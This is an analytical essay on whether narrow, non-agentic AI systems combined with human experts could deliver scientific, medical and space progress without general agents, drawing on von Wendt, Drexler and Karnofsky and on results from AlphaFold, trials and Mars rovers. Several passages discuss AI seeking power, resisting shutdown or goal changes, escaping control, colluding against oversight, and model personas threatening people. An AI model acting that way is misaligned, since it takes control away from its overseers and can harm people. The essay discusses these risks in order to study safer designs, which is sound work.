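# Narrow AI and Humans Without General Agents: Can Non-Agentic Systems Be Combined and Monitored Safely?

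## What would a future of narrow AI without general agents look like?

Developers build a narrow AI system for a single domain or kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or translating text. A general system can do most kinds of cognitive task, including tasks nobody built it for. Writers on AI usually call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it matches or exceeds people. Many of them expect narrow systems to give way to general ones that act in the world on their own. A smaller group has asked whether people could choose not to build such agents. In the strictest version of their proposal, human experts would work with many specialised systems, none of which pursues goals of its own, and would still get most of what others hope AGI will deliver, including cures for diseases, plentiful goods and settlements in space.

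Karl von Wendt, a German author of science fiction and children's books who also blogs about AI risk, argues in his 2023 essay *We Don't Need AGI for an Amazing Future* that humanity does not have to gamble on AGI. He was responding partly to the pessimism of many people who worry about AI but also believe that the world will stagnate or collapse unless a well-behaved AGI rescues it. If they are right, humanity has to take the gamble. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* describes this belief and quotes one writer who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim".

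Von Wendt argues that most technological progress so far has come from devices that each do one job. People don't use helicopters for trips to the supermarket, and a passenger drone, if one became practical, still couldn't wash the dishes. Even electricity, which serves nearly every purpose, needs many separate kinds of machine to generate, carry and use it. He sees no sign that specialised technology, including specialised AI, is near its limit. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, seemed to him worth much more to humanity than the language models that were getting the attention that year.

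Von Wendt argues that AlphaFold does not need a general model of the world that includes itself, so it will never become aware of itself or try to gain power or protect its own existence. He considers such aims a side effect of general intelligence. In a footnote, he allows that developers could train a specialised system to have them, and gives military systems as an example. Otherwise, people would set each narrow system its problem and decide what to do with the answer. Controlling narrow AI would then require controlling the people who build and use it, which he considers difficult but probably possible.

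Von Wendt concludes that enough narrow systems, combined with one another and with people, could do almost anything for us, including new science and travel through the galaxy. He illustrates this with a graph of value to humanity against intelligence. In it, the value of a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, plunges once it is intelligent enough to escape control, while a collection of narrow systems can pass the same level of combined ability and keep gaining value. The curves are sketches that aren't based on data, and "almost anything" rests on the analogy with cars and aircraft. He doesn't work out which systems any of these benefits would require.

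He concedes that an AGI that could improve its own design would combine the abilities of every narrow system and do things that no network of them could. He also accepts that building narrow systems one at a time may be harder and cost more, and that people who stick to them may never get what an AGI with the right goals could have offered. He still considers narrow AI the better choice, even though it offers less, as long as nobody can prove an AGI safe, and he suspects nobody ever will.

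Von Wendt also grants that narrow AI could be very dangerous even without AGI. Malicious people could use it to develop weapons of mass destruction or run a police state. Interacting systems, each improving some local measure, could produce a world that nobody understands and that eventually breaks down. They could also link up into something that works like an AGI and has its own goals. To prevent that last outcome, he proposes a rule that no single system or combination of systems may ever have both a strategic awareness of itself and the ability to plan and act.

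### Narrowness, agency and self-models

Von Wendt moves quickly from AlphaFold being narrow, to its having no model of itself, to its having no dangerous goals. AlphaFold has all three properties, but other systems could have some without the others, and much of the disagreement over his proposal is about which of them matters.

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world, and would choose differently if those effects changed. Tool AI supplies answers, predictions or designs and leaves the choice of action to people. Eric Drexler, a researcher at RAND Europe who previously worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that whenever someone at Oxford or DeepMind asks what an agent is, everybody agrees that there is no sharp definition, but that some systems clearly are agents and others clearly are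 not. His working test is whether a system is best thought of as directed toward goals, planning and interacting with the world. Agency is distinct from having a self-model, which is a system's representation of itself as a thing in the world. A system without a self-model is non-introspective.

Four familiar kinds of system show how these properties separate.

| System | Narrow? | Agent? | Self-model? |
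|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | Yes | No | No |
| Chess engine playing a game | Yes | Yes, within the game | No |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | No | Hardly | Yes, a thin one |
| Coding agent | In its job, though rarely in the model underneath | Yes | Yes, a working one |

The protein predictor takes in a sequence and outputs a shape. If chemists began using its predictions to make poisons instead of medicines, it would still output the same shapes for the same sequences, so it fails the test for an agent. A chess engine passes, though only within a very narrow domain. It picks each move for what the move will lead to, and if its programmers changed the rules so that losing the queen won the game, it would start giving its queen away. But it has no representation of the computer it runs on, so it will not try to stop someone from switching it off.

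A chatbot is the reverse case. It can discuss contract law and organic chemistry in one conversation, so it is not narrow, but without access to other software it only answers. It can still usually give its name, its maker and some of its limits, because companies train it to. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Drexler describes plain language models as generators that produce varied outputs on request, most of which users throw away, and denies that they seek goals. He warns in a footnote that such a model can also play a character who does seek goals, and that some of these characters have threatened people they took for enemies.

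A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail, so each action depends on the result of the last. It works in one domain, though the underlying model is normally general. It must also track facts about itself, such as which files it has permission to change and which commands it has already run. A buyer could reasonably call it a specialised product, but it has the planning and at least the beginnings of the self-awareness that von Wendt wanted to keep apart.

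So a rule against general systems would permit the chess engine and, on a loose reading, the coding agent, while a rule against agents would permit even a very general chatbot as long as it only talked. Keep The Future Human, a website with a similar proposal for superhuman tools without AGI, points out that many designs fall between the wholly narrow and the fully general. Anyone writing such a rule has to choose how much generality and how much agency to allow.

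### Instrumental goals

The aims that worry von Wendt are instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Suppose a company gives a planning system the aim of producing as much steel as possible, with no end date. Getting more money and electricity would help, as would staying switched on and keeping people from changing the aim. Nobody has to program these goals in, because a system that understands the world well enough can work them out from its original aim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes this a central part of the case for concern, arguing that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reasons to seek power over them if the agents had the wrong objectives.

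Drexler accepts the reasoning but disputes how widely it applies. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report with the same title as his talk, associates instrumental goals with final goals that have no definite scope and concern an indefinite future. A translation system that has to deliver one text by noon, with a fixed amount of computing time, gains nothing by taking over a data centre, because the attempt would only slow it down. Drexler thinks this holds at any level of intelligence. He expects organisations and some advanced agents to be drawn toward instrumental goals, however, because their aims are often open-ended.

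Drexler differs here from von Wendt, who blames general intelligence. On Drexler's account, a very general system can be harmless if its tasks have limits, while the steel planner is a problem even if it has no information beyond heavy industry. The steel case seems to favour Drexler, at least on the goal of getting more electricity. It is less clear that a planner with no representation of itself could have the goal of staying switched on, and it is harder still to say whether lacking a self-model would rule out dangerous goals altogether.

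### Tools, oracles and services

The idea of confining AI to advice predates von Wendt's essay. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces it to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, apparently introduced "tool" AI in an exchange that followed a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute. The institute was a charity that hoped to work out how to give an AGI goals in harmony with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that this effort would very probably fail. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such a machine at over 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

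His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports A to a person, along with its likely consequences and other actions that also score well. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the second step, which he believed was possible in nearly all existing software. He counted the chess program Rybka among the tools. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily list its best answers with a score for each.

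This complicates the table above, since the same chess engine is an agent when it moves the pieces and a tool when it shows a person the best move. It also shows that Karnofsky's position was far from von Wendt's, because he placed no limit on breadth. He wanted a "tool-AGI" that was general in what it could work out but confined in what it could do. One objection was that a good adviser must gather data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool takes the data D as given. If more data would help, it can report that, and a person can decide whether to collect it.

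A related line of work concerned oracles, AI systems that answer questions, though the term has caused some confusion. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and takes it to mean a question-answering system that is not an agent. Karnofsky, who had read the same literature, including a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, took it to describe an agent with its own drives that people keep in a box and try to force into being useful. Unlike a tool in Karnofsky's sense, such an agent has motives to restrain, so the box has to hold against an opponent.

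Some readers of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong were not persuaded. One answered that calling a system a tool does little to make the underlying mathematics safe, though he conceded that tools might be somewhat safer. Another described an oracle whose only drive is to make accurate predictions and which can foresee how people will react to them. Such an oracle could favour predictions that come true because it made them. A third, a system administrator, said that he writes programs to answer questions and, once the answers are reliable, lets the programs act on them with as little human input as possible. The administrator's reply rests on the most evidence of the three. Karnofsky had shown that programmers can leave out the step that carries out the action, but not that they will want to.

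Drexler's 2019 report moved the discussion from what an AI system is to what it delivers. An AI service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. His favourite example is translation. Translating chemistry books better requires knowledge of chemistry, and translating novels better requires a great deal of knowledge about people, so the ideal system might contain more knowledge about the world than any human has. In the talk, Drexler described this system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, applied to each text in turn. He did not consider it an agent, however much knowledge it contained.

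Drexler argues that a stock of such services could be general because one of the services is developing new ones. When a customer needs something that no existing system does, AI systems that specialise in parts of research and development help to design, train and test one that does. The generality belongs to the whole stock and the process that extends it. Drexler also separates learning from competence, since a product can do its job without containing the machinery that improves it. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems, and developers routinely release AI models that no longer learn.

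Drexler makes a stronger claim than von Wendt, who admits that a self-improving AGI would outdo any network of narrow systems. Drexler holds that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value", because research largely automated by AI would already improve the technology just as fast, without any single system rewriting itself. Developers have not acted as though they agree. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how the leading companies increasingly concentrate on agents that can plan, act and pursue goals across almost every human task. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that most "agentic" products instead organise work on assigned tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. He may be right about what the products do, but the market is still far from one in which buyers see no point in a general agent.

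### Who proposes, chooses, executes and oversees

To run a large project with a collection of AI services, Drexler proposes dividing the work into four roles. AI models compete to propose plans and criticise one another's proposals. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised AI agents execute the chosen plan in small pieces, each with a budget and a schedule. Other specialised systems oversee the work and report to people, who revise the plan as they learn. Drexler took this pattern from human organisations. He writes in the retrospective that the Moon landings succeeded even though nobody who worked on them understood everything about them and no single agent was in charge of the whole.

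Drexler has in mind projects such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. A national power grid is a similar project. Suppose a country wants a grid that can carry twice today's load in fifteen years, within a fixed budget, and that keeps working if any one line or power station fails. Several planning models generate different designs to meet these requirements. One relies on a few long high-voltage lines from windy coasts to the cities. Another puts batteries and small plants near the places that use the power. Separate critic systems then check the designs for weaknesses. A power-flow simulator removes each line in turn and calculates whether the rest would overload, and a weather model estimates how often the coasts are calm for a week. Most designs fail at this stage, having used some computing time.

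The surviving plans go to human decision-makers, such as a ministry, a regulator, the grid company's board, and perhaps the voters in the valleys where the pylons would stand. AI advisers explain what each plan gives up. One may be cheaper but leave a mountain region with more outages, and another may need transformers that only two factories in the world can make. In his 2018 talk, Drexler argued that people in charge would want to keep this step. He said they want to see several good options with different trade-offs rather than have a machine guess their preferences, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough to give them time to look. His example was military planning, which he chose because it is a hard case.

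The chosen plan is carried out as hundreds of separate jobs. One system works out the route of a single line between two substations, while others order equipment or schedule crews. Each has a spending limit and a deadline, and has nothing further to pursue once its job is done. Meanwhile, the overseeing systems compare invoices with budgets, satellite pictures with reported progress, and the measured load on each new line with the planned load. If they find that the ground at one river crossing is softer than the survey showed, they report it, the planning models propose new crossings, and the responsible people choose again. Drexler considers this an answer to the old worry that an AI system with a plan will resist correction, because any sensible plan already provides for its own revision.

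Once the grid is running, some decisions are too quick for anyone to review. When a tree falls on a line, protective equipment has to cut the current in a fraction of a second, and the system that then reroutes the power acts without waiting for human approval. That system is an agent by any ordinary test. Drexler accepts such agents as long as each one pursues a bounded task, and he notes that self-driving cars are agents too and that people want many services of this type. The grid company's control room staff set limits on the rerouting in advance, and the overseeing systems check afterwards whether it stayed within them.

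Von Wendt's and Drexler's pictures therefore differ more than they first appear to. Von Wendt relies on the limits of each component. A protein predictor cannot plot against anyone, so combining many such predictors is at least a promising start. Drexler relies on how the components are arranged, and warns readers not to mistake roles for systems. The division of labour, he writes, "does not imply division of competence", and models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. He would let a superhuman general model design the grid, provided that it only proposes designs, rivals and critics examine its work, and people choose. He also accepts that some components may be untrustworthy, because he expects competing systems with different training and limited contact to find it difficult to collude.

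This freedom makes Drexler's version easier to build with the AI that companies sell, but it removes the simple assurance that von Wendt drew from AlphaFold. A grid company could fill all four roles with copies of one general model. This would follow Drexler's division of roles but break his condition that the systems be diverse and independent.

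## Could narrow systems deliver abundance?

By late 2026, there were enough results to test part of von Wendt's claim that narrow systems and people could do almost anything together. Scientists, forecasters and doctors were using several narrow systems in their daily work. General systems had also begun to produce new science, and in mathematics they had moved well ahead of earlier specialised systems.

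### What narrow systems have done

AlphaFold is still the best example on von Wendt's side. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory often took a year or more of expensive work, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues in *AlphaFold* (2025). AlphaFold, trained on shapes that laboratories had already found, predicts one in minutes or hours. In 2020 its second version dominated CASP, a contest that tests predictions against measured structures that have not yet been released. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026) reports that John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that year that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction.

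The public AlphaFold database, which the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) built with Google DeepMind, holds more than 241 million predicted protein structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. It had over 3.4 million users by March 2026, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. Hassabis and colleagues estimate that laboratories would have needed hundreds of millions of years to find the first 200 million structures. Nobody would have tried, so it is more useful to look at what researchers did with the predictions. The Innovation Growth Lab, in an analysis that DeepMind cites, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Early users may already have been more productive, so AlphaFold probably didn't cause the whole increase. But if the predictions had simply replaced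 laboratory work, these researchers should have submitted fewer structures.

Moult's verdict applies only to the task the contest set. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Both problems matter a great deal for medicines, where there has been much less progress. Isomorphic Labs, a company that Google DeepMind spun out in 2021 to design drugs with models like AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in November 2026. It still had no drug candidate in clinical trials, as pharmaphorum reported in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026).

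Other companies started earlier. By one count in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 75 molecules that AI had helped to discover entered trials from 2015 on, and 67 were still in trials in 2023. Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe in a small group of people. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had passed Phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, the success rate fell to about 40%, which is typical for the industry.

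*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the drop. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and the models are good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests the idea behind the drug, such as that blocking a certain protein will slow a disease, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if that idea is wrong. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, doubt even the Phase 1 advantage, because most of these companies worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway.

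Individual drugs developed with narrow AI systems have had mixed results, and these systems have not yet produced a known cure for any disease. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs, did well in a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China, with more benefit at higher doses. Verge Genomics's candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks, including the limited efficacy that Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported for one of its drugs.

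Weather forecasting is a clearer success. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of moving air and heat for every cell, one short time step after another. A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats that step to forecast further. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one such model, AIFS, in regular service in February 2025. The centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures over its physics-based model, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency followed in December 2025. AIFS still depends on the physics-based system for the estimate of current conditions that starts each forecast, and the European centre runs the two models side by side.

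Mammography has the strongest evidence of the group because researchers tested the system in a large randomised trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on 105,934 women in Sweden whom they randomly assigned to two breast screening groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first rated each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI system's marks on anything suspicious.

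Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. An earlier analysis of the trial had found that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear scan. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance, although ecancer presents it as a 12% reduction. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

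The result is a little less impressive in raw counts than in percentages. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it (338 versus 262), but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Most of the improvement in the detection rate therefore came from extra cancers found at screening, some of which would presumably have turned up at the next round and some of which might never have caused trouble. The trial also used a single AI system and one type of scanner, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. Even so, a system that only rates breast scans saved a lot of skilled work without any sign of harm, though at least one radiologist still read every scan.

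### What general systems have done

The results from general systems are newer and, in pure science, more striking. In September 2026 an OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, by proving that the standard equations for a flowing liquid can start from a smooth state and break down after a finite time. Another AI proof concerned percolation, the study of grids in which each link is open at random. When the chance that a link is open rises past a threshold, an infinite connected cluster appears. Mathematicians had long conjectured that no such cluster exists exactly at the threshold, and the proof established this for grids in every dimension from two up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions both results and adds that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve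 open problems had no formal mathematical training.

In 2024, specialised systems were ahead of general models in competition mathematics. Google DeepMind tested two provers on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, missing both combinatorics problems, and scored one point below a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read that year's problems in English, solved five of the six within the time limit and scored high enough for a gold medal.

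This is awkward for von Wendt, because mathematics ought to suit narrow systems unusually well. Its rules are fixed, a program can check the answers, and a prover can practise on millions of problems without acting in the physical world. General models overtook the specialised provers anyway, possibly because hard proofs often borrow ideas from distant parts of mathematics, or because developers could spend far more on models that they also sell for other purposes. The second explanation would be less damaging to the case for narrow systems. Nobody has since put as much money and computing power into a specialised prover, so nobody knows how far one would have got. DeepMind also used its general Gemini model to help build both of the older provers, so they weren't purely narrow.

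In theoretical physics the change took less than two years. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 57 new problems and found that most of the research-level ones went unsolved. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems for TheoPhysEval from specialists in eleven areas, from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. Every problem had a numerical answer that a computer could check and that was hard to guess.

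One of them requires calculating the Page time, roughly the moment when information starts to come out of a black hole, in a simplified universe with four dimensions. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them, taking care at points where the quantities become infinite. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

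The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. It ran in Codex, a commercial scaffold (ordinary program code that calls an AI model, stores its results and passes them to other tools). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46. With web search switched off, both got 46, so the models had apparently memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. They ran each system only once, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

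Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known methods, and they know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. In their experience, agents asked to come up with new problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and they are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. Human experts still choose the direction. That is close to the division of labour that von Wendt and Drexler want, but the AI system is general and works as an agent for up to several hours at a time. Drexler could accept the generality, since each calculation is a bounded job that ends with an answer, but the example is harder to reconcile with von Wendt's position.

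Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, now seems to expect more from general systems than from narrow ones. In November 2025 Hassabis and colleagues called AlphaFold the template for speeding up all of science, but by the following summer the company had broken up the AlphaFold team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, told the *Financial Times* that the company had changed strategy after nine years of organising projects around single scientific challenges, according to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, in *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). The priority is now systems built on Gemini that assist scientists and eventually automate parts of research. Some of the team moved to narrower work on enzymes, fusion and genomics, so DeepMind hasn't given up on specialised science.

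### Experts with better tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the case for superhuman tools on the Keep The Future Human website. In *Engineering the future*, he argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist, and that medicine would gain enormously if biologists and chemists had powerful tools. He would rather help millions of talented people than fill a server farm with "a million digital geniuses". He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and calls that "a real cost".

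AlphaFold fits Aguirre's argument well. It took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model of 2023, and it made many biologists more productive. But Aguirre doesn't insist on systems that narrow. He points out that driving looks like a narrow task but takes a lot of general knowledge to do reliably. He suggests, for example, spending half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on making the model superhuman in a small range of tasks. He would also allow general systems that only answer questions. So GPT-6 Astra's physics scores are less of a problem for him than for von Wendt, provided that a physicist could get the same answers from a system with less autonomy. TheoPhysEval doesn't show whether that is possible, because all five systems it tested worked as agents.

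Aguirre's argument about timing is weaker. He holds that if AGI offers something that tools can't, people can wait until someone knows how to build it safely, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. But about sixty million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would exclude a great many people. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how dangerous AGI is and how long the delay would be. If the slow part of progress lies outside research, human experts with tools might take only slightly longer than AGI would.

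### Where the time goes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that most of the delay lies outside research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Each has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, people also have to test a product under real conditions, and better software doesn't speed up that testing.

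The Swedish trial, for example, enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Most of that time went on recruiting women and then waiting two years to see who developed cancer. A much better AI system would not have shortened that wait. The argument doesn't apply to theoretical physics, however, because physicists can check a calculation the same afternoon. Chandra and colleagues write that agents have rapidly become important in their research.

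Drug development is much closer to the mammography case. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to discover the molecule and eight for everything else, mainly trials. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster and changes nothing else, the total is 2/*s* + 8 years.

| Discovery | Years of discovery | Years for everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's speed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 times faster | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
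| 100 times faster | 0.02 | 8 | 8.02 |
| 10 times faster, with the rest twice as fast | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |

A tenfold speed-up over today saves 1.8 years, and a further tenfold speed-up saves 0.18 years, a little over two months. If narrow systems can deliver the first speed-up, a general system ten times better at discovery adds almost nothing, and Aguirre's "real cost" is small.

The round number for trials is roughly realistic, but the one for discovery is probably too low. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10–15 years from choosing a target to approval, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the conventional path from target to Phase 1 at three to six years. If discovery took five years instead of two, the first speed-up would save more time, cutting the total from 13 years to 8.5, but the second would still save little, cutting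 it to 8.05.

The last row of the table brings back the argument for general systems, because they aren't confined to discovery. They might find eligible patients, write the applications to regulators, plan the manufacturing and design trials that need fewer people. They might also identify early signs in the blood that a drug is working, so doctors wouldn't have to wait for the disease to run its course. Halving the other eight years would save four years, twice as much as making discovery instantaneous. Some waiting would remain, because a drug for a slow disease needs time to show its effects, but nobody knows how much of the eight years that accounts for.

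Choosing better drug targets could matter even more than saving time. About 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 are approved, so companies start roughly thirteen for each one that succeeds. If better predictions doubled the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 80% and nothing else changed, including the length of trials, the same number of starts would yield twice as many medicines. This would also address the largest cost. ProMarket, an online publication on competition and markets, notes that trials and the failures within them account for most of the $2.6 billion that a new drug is often said to cost, and that AI "has so far made almost no difference" there.

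This may not require a general system. A commenter on the forum page for *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* described life-extension drugs as the extreme case, since a proper trial could last a lifetime. The commenter thought AI might predict the effects instead, and that a distant successor to AlphaFold could do this without AGI. Perhaps it could, but it would need data on whole bodies over decades, and laboratories have no ageing data comparable to the thousands of measured structures that AlphaFold learned from. A general system would face the same gap. It might be better at deciding which experiments would fill it, although the physicists' complaints about agents' choice of problems suggest that agents weren't yet good at this in 2026. The published success rates for AI-designed drugs mostly describe molecules from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show how the newest general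 systems will affect trials. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum, who edits the trade site Drug Discovery Online, is "highly doubtful" that AI of any kind will cure most diseases within ten years.

The choice between narrow and general AI may matter less for some of the other things people mean by abundance. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* lists cheap energy first and says it faces fewer and fewer technical barriers. Regulatory barriers, for example to nuclear power, may remain, and a more intelligent reactor designer would not remove them. The same piece also predicts large productivity gains from combining robots with existing AI, but Aguirre's point about driving suggests that ordinary physical jobs may need more general knowledge than they appear to.

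The results so far support a good part of von Wendt's promise. Narrow systems can provide much better weather forecasts, earlier detection of some cancers with less work for doctors, predicted shapes for nearly every known protein and a faster supply of molecules to test. In each case, developers could define the task precisely and had many past examples to train on. The case for narrow systems is weakest in new mathematics and theory, where general systems have already done things that no narrow system has matched. Cures for most diseases, and for ageing, remain in doubt with either kind of AI. The strongest reason to think that general systems would bring them sooner is that they might shorten the eight years that follow discovery, but neither kind has done so yet.

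## Could people expand into space with narrow systems?

Von Wendt claims that people with narrow systems could even travel through the galaxy. Space is a hard test of his proposal because he relies on people to decide what to do with each answer, and distance slows those decisions. A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A machine near that star would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth.

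A machine that needs approval from Earth for every step has to wait for a signal to travel there and back each time. On 19 June 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 411.7 metres across Mars, a record for one day. If people had approved the drive ten metres at a time, with a round trip of 40 minutes, the waiting alone would have taken 27 hours, which is longer than a Martian day. Engineers therefore have to make some decisions in advance. They can give the machine a fixed set of responses and a fallback state in which it can safely wait for help. It is less clear whether that is enough when something breaks in a way nobody foresaw.

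### Exploring with robots

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operate the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021. It finished driving the distance of a marathon on 14 June 2026, according to JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). An earlier rover, Opportunity, took more than twice as long to drive that far.

People choose where Perseverance goes and what it studies. They mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, draw zones it must avoid, and limit how far it may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. Between waypoints, the navigation software maps the ground from stereo images and steers around rocks. It also compares successive images to measure how far the rover has moved, since wheels can spin in sand. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the driving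 was autonomous. But up to December 2025, the software was free to steer around hazards for only 75% of the distance, and for 23% it just followed a path sent from Earth.

When a measurement passes a limit, the rover stops and waits. In late 2024 it reached 75 metres of ground so featureless that the software couldn't track the rover's movement, and two drives ended early. The engineers knew from the mechanical design that the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres, so they switched off the usual protection and had it check for slip only every 20 metres until the view improved. In 2025 they found at least 46 faulty memory cells in a processor that helps the rover locate itself. They wrote software to keep programs from using those cells, and the rover now accepts a position only when two runs of the calculation agree to within about 10 centimetres.

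The rover had no prepared response to either problem. Engineers on Earth solved them with general knowledge and some improvisation; Maimone and colleagues count up to 60 engineers on the robotic operations team. The rover only had to stop, which works because a parked rover is fairly safe and the only loss is time. A landing is harder because a spacecraft falling through the Martian atmosphere has about seven minutes and can't stop and wait for instructions. A narrow system can still handle it, because engineers know in advance the few things a lander has to do and can rehearse them in simulation.

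A general system recently did part of the human planners' job, though it worked on Earth, not on Mars. In December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's language model Claude plan the route for two drives. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving. The model studied images from orbit, built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation with over 500,000 variables and made minor changes. For example, they adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because photographs from the ground, which the model hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance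 Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time they spend planning routes.

In Drexler's scheme, the model proposed and people chose. The planning took place on Earth, so signal delay was no reason to use a general model. Picking waypoints from images is also a well-defined task with many past examples, much like other tasks that narrow systems have done well. The general model was probably more convenient, because the engineers could give it their records instead of training a new system.

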